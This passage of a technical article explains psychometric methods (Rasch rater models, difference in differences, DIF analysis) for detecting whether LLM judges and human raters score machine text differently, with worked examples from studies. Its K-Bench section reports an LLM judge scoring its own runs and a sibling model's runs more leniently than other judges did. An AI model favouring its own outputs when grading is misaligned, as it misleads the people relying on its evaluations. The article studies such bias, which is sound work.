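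Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, traces the inflated scores to e-rater's weights for language features. Those features correlate with good reasoning in human essays but not necessarily in machine essays, so the same weights produce scores that are too high for machine essays.

Machine essays did better on some of these features, with fewer errors than human essays in usage and in mechanics such as capitals and punctuation, though hardly fewer in grammar. The two groups differed more in structure. When converted from logarithms, e-rater's measures give about 12 discourse units of 44 words each for a typical GPT-4o essay, and about 8 units of 73 words each for a typical human essay.

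None of this proves that the weights caused the inflation. Testing that would require rescoring the essays with other weights, or checking whether e-rater also overrates human essays with the same profile. If it does, the conversion depends on the kind of essay and not on who wrote it. LLM judges' scores also depend on the kind of essay. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* that GPT and Llama models without task-specific training tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than human raters did. Two collections with different shares of such essays would produce different conversions even if people wrote both. A fair test should therefore compare machine essays with human essays of similar length and quality.

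### Scoring models that disagreed about GPT text

An older study shows that a scoring model's performance on human text is a poor predictor of how it scores machine text. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023), Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues trained several kinds of scoring model on human essays only, then compared the models' scores for 15,437 human essays and 3,023 essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, across 68 prompts. Models built on transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models, scored the GPT essays 10–15% higher on average than the human ones. Older neural networks and models based on hand-chosen features scored the human essays considerably higher.

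The study did not measure the GPT essays against a human standard, so some or all of the 10–15% difference could reflect a real difference in quality. But both kinds of model were trained to predict human scores from human essays, and their scores for GPT essays diverged in opposite directions, so at least one kind must need a different conversion for GPT text.

The transformers also scored human essays more accurately, with squared errors 10–40% lower, so choosing a scoring model by its accuracy on human text would have meant choosing the kind that favoured GPT. Bevilacqua and colleagues found that the transformers gave particular weight to some words and word fragments that appeared only in the GPT essays. They suggest that familiarity from pretraining may be responsible, since the scoring models and GPT were probably trained on overlapping text.

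The result is compatible with the GRE study, where a feature-based engine scored machine essays too high, because the two studies made different comparisons. Zhong and colleagues compared e-rater with raters on the same essays, while Bevilacqua and colleagues compared a model's scores for GPT essays with its scores for human ones. An engine could score machine essays below human essays and still score them higher than raters would. The studies also used different features, and feature-based models need not all err in the same direction.

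### Group checks in automated scoring

Testing programmes already run a version of this test on human examinees. Chaitanya Ramineni and David Williamson set out the usual guidelines in *Automated Essay Scoring* (2013). For each group of examinees, the programme subtracts the average human score from the average engine score and divides by the standard deviation. The result should not exceed 0.15 for all examinees together or 0.10 for any one group. Subtracting one group's result from another's gives roughly the difference in conversions that Dorans and Holland's index summarises.

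The raters' scores for all 2,000 GRE essays have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the differences in the table are roughly in standard deviations. If each language model counts as a group, the smallest difference, Gemini's 0.30, is three times the limit for a group, and GPT-4o's 0.65 is more than six times the limit.

These checks have caught a similar failure in scoring human writers. FutureEd describes a 2012 study which found that e-rater tended to give inflated scores to students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong on the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Some students may have memorised well-structured paragraphs, which human raters easily recognised as off-topic. Hao's explanation for machine essays is much the same, that good structure can earn a high score without a relevant argument.

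A group can also fail the check even when the engine isn't responding to anything distinctive in the group's writing. When ETS researchers had GPT-4o score student essays, it scored Asian American students lower than human raters did. The Hechinger Report suggests that this may be partly because GPT-4o rarely gave 6s, while human raters had given them to many of these students. A judge that gives so few top marks would likewise penalise whichever source wrote more of the best essays.

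*Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Matthew Johnson, Xiang Liu and Daniel McCaffrey, 2022) shows how ordinary modelling decisions can create unfair scores. Developers may leave out a relevant variable or use a proxy for what they want to measure, as e-rater does when it uses language features in place of reasoning. Even the usual aim of minimising prediction error can make scores unfair, because it shrinks gaps between groups.

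### When the raters may be the biased side

All these comparisons take the human scores as the standard. Zhong and colleagues credit the raters with recognising shallow content and scoring it more accurately than e-rater, but they did not test this. Hiding the source prevented the raters from marking an essay down because of its label. It didn't prevent them from reacting to a style, or from tiring of essays that resembled one another. What the comparison measures is a difference between two unknowns:

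difference in conversions = engine's bias towards machine text − raters' bias towards machine text

The 0.65-point difference for GPT-4o could come from e-rater scoring too high, the raters scoring too low, or both. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which, so the raters need to be checked against texts whose relative quality is known in some other way.

The gap between e-rater's scores and the raters' varies by model, which suggests that the raters aren't the only cause. E-rater scored the original Llama's essays 2.22 points higher than the raters did, but Gemini's only 0.30 points higher, and the raters didn't know that either was a machine. They gave 36.5% of Llama's essays a 0 or a 1, while e-rater gave such scores to 2%. It seems more likely that many of these essays were bad and e-rater missed it than that the raters underrated them so much. For the other models, where the gap is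 mostly around 0.6 points, it is more plausible that the raters contributed.

The two sets of scores are not interchangeable, whether the error lies with the raters or with e-rater. Assuming e-rater's agreement with raters on human text holds, a programme that replaced its raters with e-rater would raise most models' essays by half a point or more relative to human essays. This is enough to reject the conversion if the aim is to reproduce the raters' scores, but it doesn't show whether humans or models write better. Finding that the same conversion held for human and machine text wouldn't show this either. If the raters and the judge both gave machine essays an extra half point for fluent prose, the conversions would match, but both sets of scores would overstate the quality of machine text.

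## Rater models: separating strictness from favouring one source

Comparing conversions takes a separate analysis for every source and every pair of evaluators. A rater model covers all the sources and evaluators in one equation, with a term for each influence on a score. Exam boards use such models because different examiners often mark different candidates, and a strict examiner may fail someone a lenient one would pass. With human and machine text, the aim is to distinguish judges that are lenient with all text from judges that are lenient only with machine text.

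### The many-facet Rasch model

The best-known rater model is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. It extends the Rasch model by adding the evaluator and by allowing more than two possible scores:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold_k

P(k) is the chance that an evaluator gives a text a score of k on a criterion, and P(k − 1) is the chance of the next score down. Quality belongs to the text, difficulty to the criterion and severity to the evaluator, and each of these is a "facet". The threshold is the extra difficulty of getting from k − 1 to k. Thresholds needn't be evenly spaced, since going from 4 to 5 may be much harder than going from 2 to 3. Quality, difficulty, severity and the thresholds are all measured in logits.

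Suppose a scale has scores of 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds of −1 for a 2 and 1 for a 3. An evaluator of severity 0.5 scores a text of quality 1 on a criterion of difficulty 0.5. Subtracting the difficulty and severity from the quality leaves 0. The logit for a 2 rather than a 1 is 0 − (−1) = 1, so a 2 is 2.72 times as likely as a 1. The logit for a 3 rather than a 2 is 0 − 1 = −1, so a 3 is 0.37 times as likely as a 2. The chances of a 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 21%, 58% and 21%, and the average score is 2.00. With an evaluator who is one logit more lenient, the chances for the same text would be 6%, 47% and 47%, and the average would be 2.40.

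*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this model for AI benchmarks because, with plain averages, a language model assigned a lenient judge can outrank one assigned a strict judge.

### Why evaluators and texts must overlap

As in the simple Rasch model, only differences between the terms affect the predictions. If a human panel scores only human essays and an LLM judge scores only machine essays, high scores for the machine essays could mean good essays or a lenient judge. What the scores can reveal depends on who scored what:

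| Design | What the scores can show |
|---|---|
| Panel scores human text, judge scores machine text | Neither the judge's severity nor the gap in quality |
| Both score human text, only the judge scores machine text | The judge's severity relative to the panel, on human text |
| Both score both | Whether the judge's relative severity changes with the source |

People end up with the middle design when they validate a judge on human text and then use it on machine text. They can then correct for the judge's severity only if that severity is the same for both sources, which is what they wanted to find out.

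Evaluators do not all have to score every text, because texts scored by more than one evaluator can link the evaluators in a chain, as anchor texts do in equating. But the texts from each source must form such a chain on their own, and if a link consists of only a few texts, every estimate that depends on it will be imprecise.

### Adding a term for the source

To let an evaluator's severity depend on the source, one adds a term for each combination of evaluator and source:

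ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold_k + bonus

Statisticians call the new term an interaction. A nonzero bonus means that the evaluator's severity changes with the group, which is called differential rater functioning. For simplicity, we set the bonus for human text to zero, so the bonus for machine text measures how much more leniently the evaluator scores machine text than human text of the same quality.

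Software usually estimates the terms by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed scores most probable. In a Rasch model, those values make each judge's predicted total score equal the actual total. The bonus follows the same rule, so if a judge gives machine texts a higher total than the texts' quality and the judge's severity predict, the estimated bonus rises until the predicted total matches the actual one.

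To test whether the bonus differs from zero, analysts divide the estimate by its standard error. A bonus of 0.5 logits with a standard error of 0.15 is 3.3 standard errors from zero, well past the usual cut-off of about 2. With many judges and sources, some bonuses will pass that cut-off by chance, so analysts also run a joint chi-square test on all of them.

Raising e to the power of the bonus gives an odds ratio of e^0.5 = 1.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.23 to 2.21. For any two neighbouring scores, the odds of getting the higher one rather than the lower are 1.65 times as great for a machine text as for an equally good human text. If the judge is equally likely to give the human text a 3 or a 4, a score of 3 or 4 for the machine text has a 62% chance of being a 4.

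### The difference in differences

A simpler version needs only four averages. On the raw score scale, suppose that an evaluator's average for a set of texts is the texts' quality minus the evaluator's severity, plus any bonus for machine text. Subtracting the human average from the machine average removes the severity, because it is in both:

judge's gap = real gap in quality + judge's bonus

panel's gap = real gap in quality + panel's bonus

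If both evaluators scored the same texts, subtracting one gap from the other removes the quality too:

judge's gap − panel's gap = judge's bonus − panel's bonus

Suppose a judge and a panel give these averages:

| | Human text | Machine text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Panel | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0.3 |

The contrast is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 points. The judge is 0.2 points harsher than the panel on human text and 0.3 points more lenient on machine text. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, these differences nearly cancel, and the overall averages are 3.80 for the judge and 3.75 for the panel. A check of overall severity would therefore show almost no problem.

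As with e-rater and the GRE raters, the contrast doesn't reveal which evaluator is at fault. Each row below would produce exactly the same four averages:

| Real gap in quality | Judge's bonus for machine text | Panel's bonus for machine text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The full Rasch model has the same problem, which analysts handle by choosing a convention. They can make the bonuses average zero across evaluators, which gives the third row, or fix the scale to the panel's scores, which gives the first row and attributes the whole 0.5 to the judge. Scoring more texts would make the 0.5 more precise but wouldn't help them choose between the rows.

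To get a standard error, we subtract the panel's score from the judge's for each text, then compare the average difference between the two sources. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.9 and there are 200 texts from each source, the standard error is 0.09 and the 95% confidence interval is 0.32 to 0.68.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) applies this contrast to peer review, using papers that received at least one human review and at least one LLM-assisted review. Scores in LLM-assisted reviews were higher than those in human reviews by 0.244 points for human papers and 0.340 points for LLM-assisted papers. Most of the leniency therefore applied to both kinds of paper. The contrast of 0.096 points (p = .058) is weak evidence of favouritism. Papers that received both kinds of review may also differ from the rest.

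Skipping the second subtraction can be badly misleading. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that a common measure of favouritism towards a model family correlated at .95 with the quality of the family's answers. They replaced it with a measure that compares different judges on the same family.

### Nine language models on a human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Pratik Sachdeva and Nathan Boudol fitted the full model to ratings of hate speech. They started with 50,070 online comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten items, from the comment's general sentiment to whether it called for genocide. They had nine LLMs rate 70 of these comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. They then estimated the LLMs' severity on the human scale by keeping the comments' hatefulness and the items' difficulty at the values estimated from the human ratings.

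Here, a severe rater is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human. Their severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, whose odds of giving the more hateful answer were 3.6 times those of a rater at zero. Severity also depended on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, most of the models became more severe, and the change was significant for four of them. For GPT-OSS 120B, the reversal cut the odds of the more hateful answer by almost half. A severity estimate therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt, and anyone comparing sources should use the same prompt for both.

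They next added a term for each combination of LLM and item, and 30 of these 90 terms were significant. All nine LLMs were more likely than expected to apply the overall label "hate speech", but they were generally less likely to call a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal. For example, one comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of human raters called it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the LLMs.

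The terms most relevant to favouritism are those for each combination of LLM and target group, such as women or Muslims. This analysis used 5,990 comments and 14 groups, and 82 of the 126 terms were significant. Even at p < .10, the loosest threshold marked in the paper's figures, chance would produce only about 13 significant terms here and 9 among the 90 item terms. All nine LLMs rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than expected, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than expected.

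Fixing the scale to the human ratings treats the human raters as unbiased, just as one row of the table assumes that the panel has no bonus. The 82 terms measure where LLMs differ from people, so some of them may come from the human raters' own sensitivities. Sachdeva found in earlier work that human annotators label comments differently when the target is a group they identify with.

People wrote all the comments, so the study doesn't test whether scoring depends on the source. The same term could test this if the group were the source of a text rather than the target of a comment. With nine judges and five sources, such as people and four language models, there would be 45 terms to estimate. The human panel would have to score text from all five sources, because a scale fixed on human text alone can't separate the quality of machine text from how much a judge favours it.

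### A judge that scored its own runs

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used the difference in differences with language models as the sources. The team works at K-Dense, which runs an AI platform for scientists, and gave nine models 178 real requests from the platform's users. Three LLM judges scored each of the 1,602 runs from 0 to 10 without being told which model had produced it. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models being scored.

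| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average for its own runs | 7.90 | 7.26 |
| Judge's average for other models' runs | 5.06 | 6.11 |
| Judge's gap | 2.84 | 1.15 |
| Same gap in the other two judges' scores | 2.01 | 1.04 |
| Contrast | 0.83 | 0.11 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own runs slightly lower than the other judges did, but it scored everyone else's about a full point lower, so its low scores for itself do not rule out favouritism. The difference between these two gaps is 0.83, twice GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of 0.42 over Claude Opus 5 at the top of the table. Both other judges put Claude first.

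The contrast depends on which judges serve as the reference, and each of these two judges was part of the reference for the other. The third judge, Qwen3.8 Max, didn't compete. With Qwen alone as the reference, the contrasts calculated from the published averages are 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.06 for Grok 4.5. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol barely changes, but Grok's small preference for its own runs disappears.

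No human scored any of the runs, so GPT-5.6 Sol could still be right about its own runs and the other two judges wrong. Qwen and Grok agree closely with each other, but they may share a bias. Two judges also can't represent LLM judges in general. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) estimated a separate effect for each of ten judges, and the effects varied so much that the judges' average preference for their own text was no longer significant.

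### Ceilings and floors

The difference in differences assumes that an evaluator's leniency adds the same number of points to every text. On a scale with a top score, it can't. Consider again the three-point scale, with a panel of severity 0.5 and a judge that is one logit more lenient. Neither has a bonus for any source. The human text has a quality of 1 and the machine text a quality of 4:

| | Human text | Machine text | Gap |
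|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 2.00 | 2.88 | 0.88 |
| Judge | 2.40 | 2.95 | 0.55 |

The panel had already given the machine text nearly full marks, so the judge's leniency had little room to raise them. The resulting contrast of −0.33 makes the judge appear to penalise machine text. By the same arithmetic, a judge stricter than the panel would appear to favour it. The problem is worst when one source is much better than the other, or when the evaluators differ a lot in severity.

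*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) shows the effect in simulated survey answers. The underlying scores contained no interactions, but rounding them to whole numbers within the limits of each answer scale created some. A test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them more often in 19 of 20 settings. The paper counts these as real interactions on the answer scale, which is fair when the points themselves matter, as with a pass mark. They mislead only when taken as evidence that an evaluator treats equally good texts differently.

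A floor can do the same damage. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far language models encourage users' one-sided emotional attachment to them, by comparing each model's scores in test and control conversations. One of its two judges hardly ever gave a 0, so the average control score was 1.21 with that judge and 0.29 with the other. This made the differences between test and control scores smaller with that judge, and negative for two Claude models. The two judges still ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation .98), so comparing rankings would not have revealed the problem.

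The remedy is to fit the ordinal model with its thresholds instead of subtracting averages. In the three-point example, this would attribute the judge's higher scores to one logit of leniency and estimate the bonus as zero. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* warns that treating the steps between ordinal scores as equal can reverse the direction of an estimated effect, and that more data doesn't fix this. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) offers formal tests for gaps between human and LLM judgments, including when evaluators choose between two texts instead of scoring them.

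An ordinal model can't recover differences that the scores never recorded, so if nearly every machine text gets top marks, the estimate of the bonus will be very imprecise. The usual form also gives all evaluators the same thresholds, which would be wrong for a judge that avoids 0. Estimating thresholds for each evaluator helps, but requires enough scores in every category.

When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model to the LLMs' ratings alone, the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order, meaning that a stronger answer did not consistently require a more hateful comment. The LLMs still agreed well with one another on violence (Krippendorff's alpha of .76), so agreement between judges doesn't show that a rating scale works. The usual fix for disordered thresholds is to merge neighbouring categories.

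Even without an ordinal model, one can compare texts that score about equally well. In K-Bench, the other judges gave GPT-5.6 Sol's runs an average of 8.1 and Claude Opus 5's an average of 8.2, so a ceiling should affect both about equally. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own runs 0.21 points lower than the other judges did, and Claude's 1.82 points lower. Brueckner and colleagues point out that the floor probably made their estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage for its own runs, 0.83 points, too small, because weak models' scores had little room to fall. Against the four stronger models from other companies, the advantage rises to 1.32. GPT-5.6 Sol also favoured GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, by 1.10, so whatever caused the preference was not specific to its own runs.

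A regression can make this check across a whole dataset. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied how earlier scores shift a judge's own scores, and related each shift to the original score's distance from the top of the scale. Scores near the top tended to fall further, but those away from it still fell by 0.23 points on average, so the ceiling couldn't be the whole explanation. One could check for source-dependent scoring in a similar way, by testing whether the contrast remains among texts in the middle of the scale.

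### Halo and other signs of misfit

The model also assumes local independence, which means that once it has accounted for quality, difficulty and severity, a text's score on one criterion should not help predict its score on another. Halo violates this assumption because a good general impression raises every score. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found correlations above .93 between criteria when LLM judges scored answers from the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark. Some of that correlation may reflect real quality, since good answers tend to be good in several ways, so the correlation that remains after the model has accounted for quality is a better measure of halo.

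The leftover correlation of .31 in Sunkavalli's audit gives an idea of how much information halo can remove. If every pair of the five criteria had that correlation, the random error in a text's average over them would have 1 + 4 × .31 = 2.24 times the variance it would have if the errors were independent. Five criteria would then provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and the usual standard errors would be a third too small. A bonus that seemed to be 2.5 standard errors from zero would be only 1.7 away. Separate calls, with a leftover correlation of .16, would raise the equivalent number of independent criteria to 3.0.

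Halo can also obscure the source of a bias. If a judge forms its general impression from polish, polished machine essays will get extra points for evidence and originality as well as for grammar. An analyst might count the extra points on all five criteria as five pieces of evidence, although they come from a single impression. Switching to human raters may not help. When Sunkavalli compared evaluators on the same rubric, one of the two human raters showed at least as much halo as any LLM judge. A simple precaution is to average each text's scores across the criteria, then calculate standard errors from the variation between texts.

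Other kinds of misfit show up in the residuals, the differences between actual scores and those the model predicts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted the model separately to eight human raters and 17 LLM judges who had scored the same 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. Both models fitted well overall, but their large residuals tended to occur on different summaries and criteria. On factual consistency, 75% of summaries had larger residuals than the LLMs' overall median, compared with 51% for the human raters. On coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Across all combinations of summary and criterion, the sizes of the human and LLM residuals correlated at only .15.

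A rater model can fit well on average but badly on particular criteria, and a single bonus for each source will miss some of these problems. If a judge is one logit too lenient with machine essays on organisation and one logit too strict with them on evidence, its average bonus may be zero even though it scores neither criterion fairly.

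## Differential item functioning: rubric criteria that treat the sources differently

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis checks each rubric criterion separately, so it can catch a judge whose leniency on organisation cancels out its strictness on evidence. A criterion has DIF if equally good texts from different sources have different expected scores on it. Here, human text is the reference group (the baseline) and machine text is the focal group (the group being checked).

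DIF is uniform if one source has about the same advantage at every level of quality. It is non-uniform if the advantage grows, shrinks or changes direction as quality rises. For example, a judge might give weak machine essays too much credit for organisation but score strong ones fairly.

Analysts cannot observe quality, so they have to match texts on a substitute, usually the total rubric score. This works well enough on long exams but causes most of the problems with judged text.

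### The Mantel-Haenszel method

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised their method in 1959 for studies of disease. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discussed its use on test items, and ETS adopted it for detecting DIF. The method sorts texts into bands by total score, compares the sources within each band and pools the results into a common odds ratio:

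α = Σ (human passes × machine fails / N) / Σ (human fails × machine passes / N)

N is the number of texts in a band, and Σ sums over the bands. Suppose that each text either passes or fails the criterion "is clearly organised", and that each band contains 100 texts from each source:

| Total score | Human passes | Human fails | Machine passes | Machine fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
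| Middle | 50 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 88 | 12 |

Every band has 200 texts, so N cancels:

α = (20 × 70 + 50 × 35 + 80 × 12) / (80 × 30 + 50 × 65 + 20 × 88) = 4,110 / 7,410 = 0.555

An α of 1 would mean no DIF. Here, the odds of passing are 1/0.555, or 1.8, times as great for a machine text as for a human text in the same band. The ratio is close to 1.8 in each band, so the DIF is uniform. ETS converts α to a scale called delta, on which positive values favour the focal group:

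delta = −2.35 × ln(α) = −2.35 × ln(0.555) = +1.38

It then sorts items into three classes. NCES's *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria* (2008) gives the rules for NAEP, the US government's national assessment of schoolchildren:

| Class | Size of delta, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|
| A (no DIF) | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B (weak) | Everything between A and C |
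| C (strong) | Above 1.5, and significantly above 1 |

The example is class B in favour of machine text. Its standard error is 0.45, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.3, so even with 300 texts from each source, the true value could be in the range of class A or C. Winsteps' *DIF*, a help page for Rasch software, converts the cut-offs of 1 and 1.5 to 0.43 and 0.64 logits.

These classes suit long tests better than rubrics. The pass rates in the example differ by 11 percentage points on average. A difference of that size on one item would shift the total by about 0.35% of full marks on a 31-item exam like the one in Briggs's chapter, but by 2.2% on a rubric with five pass/fail criteria. A criterion in class A could therefore still matter when the gap between sources is small.

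The example also has no impact, because both sources have the same number of texts in each band. Suppose instead that the 300 machine texts were better overall, with 50 in the low band, 50 in the middle and 200 in the high band, and that the pass rate within each band stayed the same. Then 74.5% of them would pass, compared with 50% of the human texts. If the human texts were spread across the bands in the same way, 65% would pass. So 15 points of the 24.5-point gap are impact and 9.5 are DIF, provided that human and machine texts in the same band are equal in quality.

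### Non-uniform DIF and graded scores

The common odds ratio can miss non-uniform DIF completely. If machine texts passed 35, 50 and 65 times in the three bands, the criterion would clearly favor weak machine texts and disadvantage strong ones by the same amount. These effects would cancel, and α would be exactly 1.

Logistic regression can detect this, and its ordinal form also handles criteria with more than two scores. Scott, Fayers and colleagues (2010), in *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments*, write the model as

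ln(P(score ≤ k) / P(score > k)) = b0_k + b1 × match + b2 × source + b3 × match × source

The match is usually the total score, and source is 0 for human text and 1 for machine text. If b2 differs from zero, the criterion has uniform DIF. If b3 differs from zero, the source's effect depends on the total score, so the DIF is non-uniform. Because the model predicts the chance of scoring k or lower, a negative b2 means machine texts get higher scores.

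With enough texts, even trivial DIF is statistically significant, so analysts also look at how much the source terms improve the model's fit, measured as a rise in R². Scott and colleagues describe two competing sets of cut-offs. In the first, a rise of 0.035 is moderate DIF and 0.070 is large, while in the second the thresholds are 0.13 and 0.26. A rise of 0.10 would therefore be large by the first set and negligible by the second, so a count of flagged criteria means little without the cut-off used.

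The standardized mean difference is easier to interpret. It is the average difference in score between machine and human texts in the same band, weighted by the share of machine texts in each band and divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the pass/fail example, the difference is 0.11 and the standard deviation about 0.49, giving 0.22. *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives cut-offs of 0.17 for moderate DIF and 0.25 for strong DIF, so 0.22 is moderate, which agrees with class B. Like the common odds ratio, the standardized mean difference can hide differences that cancel across bands.

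IRT likelihood-ratio tests avoid matching on an observed score. The analyst fits one model in which the criterion has the same difficulty for both sources, then another in which its difficulty can differ. The other criteria keep the same difficulties in both models and so serve as anchors. The test statistic is

G² = 2 × (log-likelihood with separate difficulties − log-likelihood with one difficulty)

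If the log-likelihoods were −5,204.1 and −5,210.4, G² would be 12.6. Because there is only one extra difficulty to estimate, chance would produce a value at least that large about 4 times in 10,000. A five-point criterion has four thresholds, so letting them all differ between sources would add four parameters instead of one.

The model allows for error in the total score because it estimates a separate distribution of quality for each source. But it needs more data, and its results depend on how well it fits. It was also less sensitive to uniform DIF than Mantel-Haenszel in simulations by Kondratek and Grudniewska (2014, *Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection*).

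Scott and colleagues suggest at least 200 respondents per group for logistic regression. The number of tests also grows quickly. Comparing each of five language models with human writers on 11 criteria, for both kinds of DIF, takes 110 tests. By chance alone, five or six of these would be significant at the 5% level.

### Why a rubric makes a poor matching score

One biased item hardly affects the total on a 40-item exam, but on a four-criterion rubric it makes up a quarter of the total. Suppose a judge adds 0.8 points to every machine text for grammar and scores the other three criteria fairly. The bonus raises the average of the four criteria by 0.2, so matching on the average pairs each machine text with human texts that are 0.2 points better. Grammar then appears to favour machine text by 0.6 points instead of 0.8, and each fair criterion appears to penalise it by 0.2.

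Scott and colleagues call these false effects on fair items pseudo-DIF. In a logistic regression, the effects across all items must sum to roughly zero, so a real effect on one item creates opposite effects on the rest. With only two criteria, the effects would be equal and opposite, and no one could tell from the scores which criterion was at fault.

The usual remedy is purification, which means removing items flagged for DIF from the matching score and running the analysis again. NCES's *NAEP Specifications in DIF Procedures* describes a two-step version. However, Zwick, Ye and Isham found in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures* (2013) that purification doesn't always make the results more accurate. Scott and colleagues doubt that it suits short scales, because every item removed makes the match less precise. Removing one criterion from a four-criterion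 rubric would leave only three for matching, and the removed criterion might have only pseudo-DIF.

In *DIF detection with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure*, Socha, DeMars and colleagues (2015) recommend combining purification with thin matching where feasible. Thin matching gives each total score its own band instead of pooling several scores. Five criteria scored from 1 to 5 have 21 possible totals, so 200 texts per source would leave an average of fewer than ten texts per source in each band.

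Random error in the matching score causes false DIF even when every criterion is fair. If a text's matching score is far from its source's average, some of that distance is probably luck. The best estimate of the text's quality is therefore closer to the average:

estimated quality = source average + reliability × (matching score − source average)

Suppose human texts average 3 and machine texts average 4, and the matching score has a reliability of 0.67 within each source. A human text and a machine text both score 3.5. Their estimated qualities are 3.33 and 3.67, so the machine text is probably better by a third of a point. A perfectly fair criterion would then seem to favour machine text. In general, the hidden difference is

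(1 − reliability) × real gap between the sources

If any two criteria correlate at .4 within a source, the standard formula for the reliability of a total gives these figures. The matching score here leaves out the criterion under study:

| Test | Reliability of the matching score | Hidden difference per point of real gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4-criterion rubric | .67 | 0.33 |
| 11-criterion rubric | .87 | 0.13 |
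| 31-item exam | .95 | 0.05 |

*Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact* (DeMars, 2010) describes this problem for exam candidates. DeMars adds that on multiple-choice items, a model that ignores guessing can also produce apparent DIF when the groups differ a lot in ability. A judge that occasionally passes even very poor texts could have the same effect.

Two other sources are more reassuring. *An Analytical Evaluation of Two Common-Odds Ratios as Population Indicators of DIF* found that matching on the observed score and on true ability gave similar Mantel-Haenszel results, even when the groups' distributions were fairly different. Riley (2011) found in *Considering Large Group Differences in Ability in DIF Analysis* that the DIF methods used with Rasch models were robust to large differences in ability between groups, though he did not check how often they detected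 real DIF.

The findings are probably compatible. If the Rasch model holds exactly, two texts with the same total have the same chance of passing a given criterion, whatever their sources' averages, as long as the total includes that criterion. This is a good reason to follow Scott and colleagues' advice to keep the studied criterion in the total used for matching, even though doing so seems circular. But the result doesn't hold if some criteria track quality more closely than others, which is likely in a rubric that ranges from spelling to originality.

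The match is even less trustworthy when the same judge produces both the matching score and the criterion score. If the judge misreads an essay and marks it down on every criterion, the analysis will match it with essays that really are weak. If the judge gives one source an equal bonus on every criterion, the analysis will show no DIF, because the bonus raises the matching score by the same amount.

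Halo can hide most of a bias in this way. Suppose a judge adds one point to machine essays for grammar, and the good impression raises their scores on each of four other criteria by 0.8 points. The average bonus is 0.84 points. After matching, grammar appears to favour machine essays by 0.16 points and the other four criteria appear to penalise them by 0.04 points each, although the judge has overrated them on all five.

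Kwako and colleagues studied answers to an English speaking test by about 15,000 American pupils with ten different native languages. They matched pupils on their results in listening, reading and writing, so a biased speaking score could not affect the match. In grades 9–12, the human raters' scores had an average DIF between native-language groups of 0.196 standard deviations, which is moderate. Scores from BERT, an early language model trained to imitate the raters, had 0.025 more, a statistically significant difference but too small to matter much. Essays don't come with separate test results, and if they are matched on a human panel's ratings instead, the analysis depends on the panel being fair.

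### Humans and chatbots taking the same test

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues avoid some of these problems in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026) by using longer tests with fixed answer keys. They gave six chatbots a 22-item chemistry test and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam. Each chatbot took each test 20 times. The comparison groups were 931 students for the chemistry test and over 4,800 people for the entrance exam.

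On the chemistry test, the chatbots got 76% of the answers right and the students got 71%, but the differences on some items were much larger. On item 6, which involved interpreting a diagram, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs were right. On item 16, about a series of changes to a solution, 43% of students and 92% of chatbot runs were right.

Logistic regression flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 entrance exam items, while Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 and 29. Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random samples of the human test-takers and repeating both analyses 50 times. Mantel-Haenszel flagged many items at least once. Logistic regression flagged none on the entrance exam but repeatedly flagged three chemistry items that were barely correlated with the rest of the test. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend logistic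 regression, limited to items that correlate at .20 or more with the rest of the test.

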